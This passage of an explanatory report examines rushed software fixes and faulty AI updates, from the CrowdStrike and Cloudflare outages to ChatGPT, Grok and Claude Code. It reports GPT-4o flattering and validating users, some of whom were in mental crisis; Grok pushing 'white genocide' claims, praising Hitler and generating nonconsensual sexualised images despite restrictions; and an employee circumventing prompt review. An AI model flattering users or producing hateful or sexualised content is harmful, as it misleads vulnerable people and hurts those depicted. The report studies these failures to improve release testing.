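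CrowdStrike described the update, which was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, as "part of regular operations". It could have failed even if nobody was in a hurry, because the tests and the validator were too narrow and there was no staged rollout. CrowdStrike had also trusted this release process partly because earlier updates had succeeded, but past successes are weak evidence about the first release that does something new, and none of the earlier updates had used the 21st input.

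CrowdStrike quickly changed the validator to allow only wildcards in the 21st field, which prevented the same crash, and planned to make corrected software available to all customers by 9 August. It also added tests without wildcards, introduced staged rollouts for Rapid Response Content, let customers control when they received it, and hired two outside firms to review the code. CrowdStrike said this exact failure could not happen again, but its analysis came out only 18 days after the outage, too early to show whether the broader changes made other failures less likely.

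### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the features it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file for the company's bot-detection system began returning duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's newer traffic software failed and showed visitors error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.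 Many faults in AI models similarly produce wrong outputs without stopping the software.

Engineers had introduced the database change gradually, so some of the new files were good and others were bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led Cloudflare to suspect an attack at first. An automated test detected the fault within three minutes of the first errors, but most traffic did not recover for another three hours.

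The second outage, on 5 December, began with Cloudflare's emergency response to a critical flaw that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect larger requests so that it could protect more customers. In its report on the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) said it released this change gradually. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests, so they switched the tool off. That second change went through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. It triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the off switch on that type of rule before. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

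Cloudflare's engineers had therefore used the slow route to release the urgent protection and the fast one for a minor change, turning off an internal tool. They had followed the standard procedure for the off switch. Urgency still played a part, since they would not have changed the firewall that day without the React flaw, but nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the tool had to be turned off everywhere within seconds.

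In both outages, Cloudflare sent out a configuration change without a staged rollout, and in November it also had no adequate check on the file before sending it out. By December the company knew that configuration changes lacked a staged rollout and had started but not finished fixing this.

Cloudflare then froze changes to its network while it improved its safeguards. Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that it had completed the work. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and software reverses them if it detects a problem. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. More than 200 staff also took part in an emergency drill in April.

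The company believes that these measures would have prevented both outages, but the best test of them so far was another outage, caused by part of the safety programme itself. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare released an automated task to replace a risky manual process for deleting blocks of internet addresses at customers' request. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a faulty query made the task start deleting every block that customers had brought to the network. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it, and full recovery took more than six hours.

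Haste probably did not cause the February failure. Developers had added the code to the system 15 days before releasing it. They had reviewed and tested the feature, but had not tested the case where the task ran by itself. The task worked through the addresses gradually, which limited the damage. This supports slow releases in general, but the outage is weak evidence about the finished programme because Cloudflare had not yet installed the staged rollout it planned for this system.

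### Haste or a permanent fast lane

| Failure | Time pressure | Main problem with the checks | Time from first harm to recovery or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A fixed launch date | No second review and no automatic stop | About 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None reported | Tests too narrow, no staged rollout | 78 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | None reported for the database change | No adequate check on the file, no staged rollout | About 3 hours |
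| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Response to a security flaw | No staged rollout for configuration | 25 minutes |

None of these accounts describes a firm skipping a check it normally ran. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each had a permanent, faster process for releasing some changes, which explains their failures better than haste does. Knight's controls were weak before it had a deadline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an outside commentary, also blamed both Cloudflare outages on global configuration changes.

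A company usually has a faster release process because someone once decided that a whole category of changes was urgent. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both wanted to respond to attackers quickly, so they released routine changes as fast as urgent ones. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant changes to its network are "rarely necessary". An AI developer could gradually start doing the same with changes to its system prompt.

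Fast lanes are defensible because long manual checks on every release would be impossible. Cloudflare rebuilds one file every five minutes, which means more than 100,000 releases a year, and nearly all of them do no harm. But a single bad file could reach the whole network, so limiting how far each release can spread is a more practical remedy than spending longer on each one.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became well known for failing badly. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote the accounts of their own failures, and a company may be more willing to admit that it lacked a procedure than that its staff cut corners. A regulator wrote the account of Knight's failure, but the firm settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

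### How often fixes are faulty

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues found that about 15–24% of the fixes they sampled for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system were incorrect. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones, that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex, badly structured programs.

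*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) gives a much newer estimate for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Kernel developers usually record which earlier change they are repairing, so Beale could count the later repairs each fix needed. He also summarises a study by Li and Paxson of more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects.

AI tools now write many fixes. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tested what happens when a language model repeatedly repairs code that sets up computer systems. It counted a failure if any round of repair made security worse in some respect.

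| Source | Sample | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Fixes in four operating systems | The fix was incorrect | 15–24% |
| Capers Jones | Estimate for the software industry | The repair added a defect | About 7% |
| Li and Paxson | More than 4,000 security fixes | The fix was incomplete | About 7% |
| Li and Paxson | The same fixes | The fix caused a regression | About 5% |
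| Beale | 71,206 Linux fixes from 2018 to 2023 | A later repair within two years | 7.6 repairs per 100 fixes |
| *Does Fixing Break Security?* | 5,968 series of AI repairs | Security became worse at some point | 13.8%, or 3.3% on a strict count |

The rates differ partly because the definitions differ. An incomplete fix may leave users no worse off than before, while a regression does new damage. Beale's figure counts repairs rather than faulty fixes, so one bad fix can count several times. It also leaves out repairs that developers did not label.

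His data are most useful for showing when problems appear. For every 100 fixes, developers made 2.4 further repairs within 30 days, 5.2 within 180 days and 8.4 within three years. An operator that watched each fix closely for only a month would have missed about 70% of the repairs needed over three years, which is a problem for anyone who relies on quick rollback.

Small patches to conventional software are safer on average than large ones. Fixes that changed one or two lines needed 2.3 further repairs per 100 within two years, compared with 35 per 100 for fixes of 81 to 160 lines. The failures at Knight, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare show that the exceptions can be severe. The research on fine-tuning gives much less reason to trust small changes to a language model.

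Repairing a faulty fix can introduce another fault. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases where the repair of one regression caused the next. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a security patch that rejected most valid device names and created a new way to disable the system. It recommends testing patches for new faults as well as checking that the original attack no longer works.

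### What research on urgent fixes can show

These rates cover fixes of all kinds, so they cannot be used to work out how much worse urgent fixes are. Researchers have only recently begun to collect data on urgent fixes. In *HotBugs.jar*, Hanna, Sarro and colleagues (2025) compiled what they describe as the first dataset of hotfixes, which they define as urgent, unplanned changes to live systems that address time-critical problems. From more than 190,000 code changes in ten Apache projects, they confirmed 679 hotfixes and could reproduce 110 of the faults with tests. The dataset is designed for testing repair tools and does not compare failure rates for urgent and planned fixes.

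Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review of the field, describes one study of Google Play that treated an app update as an emergency if it came soon after the previous one. Another study counted updates that developers called hotfixes or released outside the planned cycle to repair critical bugs. An app that normally updates every few days might have many emergencies under the first definition and none under the second.

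Even a good comparison of urgent and ordinary fixes could mislead, because emergencies may involve harder problems. Suppose a fix fails 20% of the time for a hard fault and 5% of the time for an easy one, however fast the team works. If 60% of urgent faults are hard but only 20% of ordinary ones are, urgent fixes will fail 14% of the time and ordinary fixes 8%, even if nobody skips a test.

Who is available to make the fix can also matter. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That figure alone does not prove that unfamiliarity causes mistakes, since these developers may also make many correct fixes. But a night-time emergency makes it more likely that someone unfamiliar with the code will repair it.

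Emergencies also force people to act on a partial diagnosis. Knight removed the working code, and Cloudflare's engineers at first looked for an attacker. Emergencies often require tools that staff rarely use, too, such as an off switch that nobody has tried on a particular kind of rule. More time for the usual tests would not fix either problem, though practising for emergencies might.

Finally, code that needs fixing may be harder to get right. Beale found that fixes of up to 320 lines needed 1.1 to 1.5 times as many later repairs as ordinary changes of the same size. Part of the apparent danger of emergency patches may therefore come from the code being patched.

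### The surge in patches in 2026

AI tools have made this question more pressing by finding far more flaws for people to fix. Beale counted about 3,000 fixes a year for recorded security flaws in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025, and 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. The typical flaw had been in the code for 4.9 years, compared with a little over three years for flaws fixed before the surge.

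The rate of repairs to kernel fixes less than a month old fell by about half between 2025 and the period from May to September 2026. The rate for fixes one to six months old barely changed, while repairs to older fixes increased sharply. So far, this is the opposite of what one might expect if the rush were making new patches worse, since developers would then have to repair them sooner.

This is some evidence that faster patching isn't necessarily worse patching. But Beale measured completed repairs rather than reported faults, so an overloaded team might just be taking longer to correct its latest mistakes. The kernel also has unusually thorough review, and an operator installing hundreds of patches faces a different problem from the developers who write them.

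The volume of patches also makes them harder to sort by risk. In July, Alsawaf's *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a message to a security mailing list, quoted a participant who thought prioritising individual kernel changes was no longer feasible. An operator might then install all the patches at once, which would make faults harder to trace.

In November 2026, a series of outages made many people suspect that rushed patches were already causing widespread damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures within a week at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The FAA outage stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked to one another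 or to a cyberattack.

In the case that officials have most clearly linked to urgent patching, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed patches that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. The NSA said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, but neither shows whether the agency skipped any checks.

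McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a broader claim from the Washington Sun. Citing three anonymous sources, the Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused the outages. This is much weaker evidence than a published technical report, and the claim does not fit every case. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer.

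If many organisations were patching old systems at the same time, several unconnected outages could have the same cause. Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernise their equipment, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). To tell whether haste was to blame, investigators would need to know which checks each organisation normally ran, which it ran this time, and how many equally urgent patches caused no trouble.

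## AI updates that reached users with faults

Some AI developers have published accounts of which checks they ran before a faulty release and what those checks found. Investigators of the November outages have no such account. These accounts help show whether the normal checks, fully applied, would have caught the fault.

The best-documented cases involve three products: OpenAI's ChatGPT; Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that also replies to posts on his social network X; and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The table sorts their faulty releases by the five kinds of missing check.

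| Release | What went wrong with the checks | Would the normal checks, fully applied, have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One missing, others too narrow, a warning overruled | No, unless managers had heeded the warning |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | Review omitted | Probably |
| Grok, 7 July 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Two tests missing | No |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Warning overruled | They did detect a small loss of quality |
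| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Too narrow | No |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | Too narrow | No |

None of the developers reported time pressure behind any of these releases. They hurried later, when they had to repair the damage, and in most cases they have published little about how they tested the repairs.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which score its answers. The April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes that included fresher data and work on memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

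Giving more weight to the users' signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.5, while the users' signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

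How OpenAI chose between candidates probably made this worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. OpenAI chose a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers, and it made them more likely to return each day. If users like flattery, picking the most popular of several candidates will tend to select a flattering one, so the A/B test may have helped select the fault as well as failing to detect it.

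Accounts of the overruled warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers overruled a fairly specific warning.

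A sycophancy test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was working on its own. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A week spent finishing the sycophancy test might have prevented the release, while another week of the same offline tests and user trials would probably have produced the same favourable results.

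### The Sunday-night patch and the rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took around 24 hours |
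| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer account |

OpenAI did not publish the wording of its Sunday-night patch or any tests of it. The wording became public only because a user had extracted the prompts from ChatGPT. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

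An OpenAI employee announced the patch as the "first fix" and blamed the original system message for the flattery. The company later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, so at least one person involved had misdiagnosed the fault when the patch went out. The patch may still have helped, since an instruction to avoid flattery can work regardless of its cause, but OpenAI published no measurements of its effect.

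Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said system prompts were too blunt to reliably steer nuanced behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025), which was a reason not to expect much from a system-prompt patch. Light testing was much easier to justify for this patch than for a prompt OpenAI planned to keep, because the patch was only a stopgap until the rollback finished.

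The rollback reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy but did not remove it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The default model became clearly less validating only when GPT-5 replaced it in August.

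The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how much harm GG did, because some began before the rollback and there is no comparison with people who used a different version. They do suggest that an operator should test an earlier version for the same fault before restoring it.

Besides blocking launches over bad behaviour, adding tests for sycophancy and letting volunteers try some updates, OpenAI promised in its two statements to:

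- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- broaden its offline tests and improve its A/B tests
- test more thoroughly whether models follow its published statement of intended behaviour
- base training more on users' long-term satisfaction than on their immediate reactions
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

These promises would make a repeat of the April release less likely, and OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. But the promises mostly concern planned launches, and OpenAI did not commit to any particular test for prompts it rewrites at short notice, such as on a Sunday night.

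### Grok's two prompt failures

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented its normal review of prompt changes.

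This is the clearest public example of an omitted check. A reviewer would probably have caught the change, because it was an instruction in ordinary language with an obvious purpose. But xAI did not say who made the change or how that person avoided the review, and it did not describe any emergency that might have led staff to skip it. Slower releases would not have helped if an employee could still bypass the reviewers. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so the company had three months' warning of the problem.

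xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every edit, to add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated code that fed into the Grok account, which unexpectedly brought back discarded instructions. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account.

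Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, and the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept replying for at least three hours after they noticed. A monitoring team can shorten an incident only if someone on it can switch the system off. xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

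xAI looked for the cause using ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. It identified three harmful lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to be engaging and reply like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to produce more of it.

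The line about tone closely resembles the one in ChatGPT's old prompt, which OpenAI decided had not caused its problem. A reviewer who read such a line alone could reasonably approve it. Its effect seems to depend on the model, the other instructions and the conversation, so the developer has to test the whole prompt.

xAI's explanation is open to some doubt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. This change and the discarded instructions may both have contributed. If the discarded instructions were the main cause, publishing the prompt would not have protected users unless the published text contained everything the model received.

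The July release is hard to classify because xAI described its experiments after the failure but no tests before it. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked what checks xAI had added after May and whether evaluations before either update had shown warning signs. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI skipped a test, did not have one, or used one that was too narrow.

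After the July failure, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. By 15 July it had edited a prompt again because the newer Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes looked up what Musk thought (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become less capable. The fault had no reported connection with safety, but the case is useful evidence because Anthropic described its tests in unusual detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the software around the model. The model's weights stayed the same.

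| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, less reasoning made the answers slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. The company accepted that trade-off despite the mild warning about quality, and users disliked it. The tests had measured roughly what they were supposed to measure.

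The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour away, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted reasoning every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept forgetting why it had made earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by Anthropic's own staff.

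These checks missed the error because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the error in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when it could see all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

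The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested this for several weeks and saw no regressions. During the later investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately withdrew the limits.

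Anthropic found the problem with a wider set of tests. It had already given the original tests plenty of time, so running them for more weeks would probably have revealed nothing. This is good evidence that the breadth of testing can matter more than its duration, although Anthropic knew by then that something was wrong and had good reason to look harder.

The case also suggests that small, separate releases are easy to diagnose only if the developer can see the effect of one before adding the next. Anthropic released these changes weeks apart, but the first two overlapped for 12 days and affected different groups of users. The complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first the company could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

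Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, test the effect of every line, and make prompt changes easier to review. Instructions meant for one model would apply only to that model. More staff would use the exact version that customers have, and the automated reviewer would see more of the surrounding code. For any change that might make the model less capable, the company would add a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual rollout.

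That last safeguard depends on someone recognising which changes carry the risk. Anthropic saw deleting old reasoning as a way to save time and money, so its staff might not have applied the stricter process to it. The promise about system prompts is stronger because it covers every edit.

Some users were not satisfied. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports one user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is weak evidence against the company's account. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first. That finding is consistent with the faults Anthropic found, but it does not show how much each fault contributed.

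### ChatGPT's update for people in distress

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while it was still developing better tests of how the model responded to people in mental or emotional distress. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself in April, sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, acknowledged that a model's safety training could weaken during a long conversation and said the company was working on an update to GPT-5. OpenAI released the update on 3 October.

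That took at least 38 days, and OpenAI did not say it had shortened any checks, so this may not count as an emergency update. The wait still put users at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, although only some of them would have received a harmful answer.

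OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, because these had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. This let OpenAI protect some users sooner, with a model it already had, while it retrained the default one. However, the software that redirected the messages was new, and OpenAI tested it on live users. Willison (2025) reproduces an explanation that the head of ChatGPT posted in late September after users reacted strongly to the switching.

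More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave other advice for the October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. The first four rows of the table show the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules when requests were deliberately difficult.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
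| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions: made-up answers | 49% | 52% |

The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so its normal checks could not have measured the two largest weaknesses, even with more time.

The improvement is probably smaller than these two rows suggest. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was almost certain to score low. The share of unacceptable answers fell by about 90% on the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesirable answers fell by 65% in real conversations about mental health. Clinicians also preferred the new model, but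 they compared it with GPT-4o, and any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

The update may also have made ChatGPT slightly less reliable on facts. Made-up answers rose by three percentage points on a factual test of about 4,000 questions. Chance would typically move each figure on a test of that size by around one point, so the rise is probably real. Training a model to respond better to distress has no obvious connection with factual recall, so OpenAI could detect such a decline only by rerunning an unrelated test.

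OpenAI released the update on 3 October and published the addendum on 27 October. The delay does not show that it tested late. The company says it runs structured tests before deployment, and it could measure the effect on real conversations only once people were using the new version. But it did not give a date for each test, so outsiders cannot confirm which ones it had finished by 3 October.

OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models. When it introduced another safety measure for sensitive conversations in May 2026, it also checked for side effects and reported that answers in everyday chats remained broadly comparable.

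### Restricting Grok's images in January 2026

In January 2026, xAI made an urgent fix to Grok that covered only part of the product. Researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images of people every hour (Nolan, 2026). On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but subscribers could still use it.

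X announced stronger restrictions on 14 January. According to the German broadcaster DW, these stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then tried to get round the new limits. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that Grok's public account was producing far fewer sexualised images, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request, even when the reporters warned that the people in them had not consented.

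The restrictions were therefore incomplete, although nothing suggests they made Grok worse. In the statement DW quotes, X described the measures but mentioned no tests, so xAI may have overlooked the chatbot or chosen to restrict the public account first. Sending the same requests to both would have revealed the gap, and nine reporters could do that without access to the model's code.

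## What a short evaluation can and cannot detect

Nine reporters could find the gap in Grok's image restrictions because the separate chatbot readily produced the images. A fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 is much harder to find, yet it would occur 10,000 times a day on a service that gives 100 million daily answers. How much an operator can learn in a few hours depends mostly on how many prompts it can run and how closely they resemble real use.

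### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and an operator tests n requests chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures at that limit, with 100 million answers a day |
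|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the limit. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one bad answer in 300 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 1.6%.

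A 1% limit on the failure rate may be good enough for bad jokes, but it is useless for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers look for such dangerous failures with deliberate attacks instead of random requests.

### Telling whether the new version is worse

An operator with an urgent fix usually wants to know whether the new version fails more often than the old one, which takes more prompts than finding a single failure. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 2%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. If it tests each version on separate prompts, the number it needs per version is about

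n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

With p1 = 0.01 and p2 = 0.02, n is about 2,300. The factor of 7.85 comes from the error rates the operator has chosen. Detecting a modest drop in a general score takes a similar sample size. An operator would need about 2,900 questions per version to detect a fall from 80% to 77% correct, which is roughly the size of the drop that Anthropic's first tests of Claude Code's word limits missed.

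Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Only prompts that one version passes and the other fails help show which version is worse. Suppose there are six such prompts and the new version fails all of them. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all six results would favor the same version is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. The number of prompts needed to find six such differences depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap.

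| How the new version reaches a 2% failure rate | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| It fails wherever the old one failed, and on another 1% | About 790 |
| It corrects half the old failures and adds 1.5% | About 1,570 |
| Its failures have no connection with the old ones | About 2,320 |

A narrow patch probably belongs near the top of this table and a retrained model further down. Language models also answer with some randomness, so the same version may pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. This adds disagreements unrelated to the update and makes pairing less useful. Even so, a paired run takes no more work than an unpaired one of the same size, and it produces a list of negative flips, which an average score doesn't show.

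### Fifty tests and a false alarm

An operator that runs many tests has the opposite problem. Suppose it runs 50 independent tests on an update that changes nothing, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference anyway. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, and on average there will be 2.5. Real test suites often contain several tests of similar behaviour, which tend to go wrong together, so the true chance is usually somewhat lower. But it is still high, and staff who see a warning on nearly every release may stop taking warnings seriously.

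The operator can require stronger evidence before a test raises an alarm. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,000 prompts per version instead of 2,300. Alternatively, the operator can repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts. The chance that at least one false alarm occurs in both rounds is about 12%. However, a real regression that each round has an 80% chance of detecting will be detected in both only 64% of the time. Bank supervisors face the same trade-off when they decide how many breaches of a VaR model to tolerate.

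As with the FDA's change plans, the operator should set its rule for responding to alarms in advance, because someone eager to release a fix can dismiss almost any single alarm as one of the 2.5 expected by chance.

### Test prompts are not a random sample of use

These calculations assume that the operator draws each test prompt independently from the requests the model will receive in use, which is rarely true. Testers often write a template and vary the details. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates, and the ten versions of each template always pass or fail together, the operator has effectively run only 30 trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

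Testers also favour prompts that earlier models failed. These are good for finding weaknesses, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average use. They may not even show whether a behaviour is becoming more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance. Replaying randomly chosen past conversations predicted it correctly in 12 of the 13.

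A test can be badly misleading if all its items have the same correct answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so the drop came from a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability.

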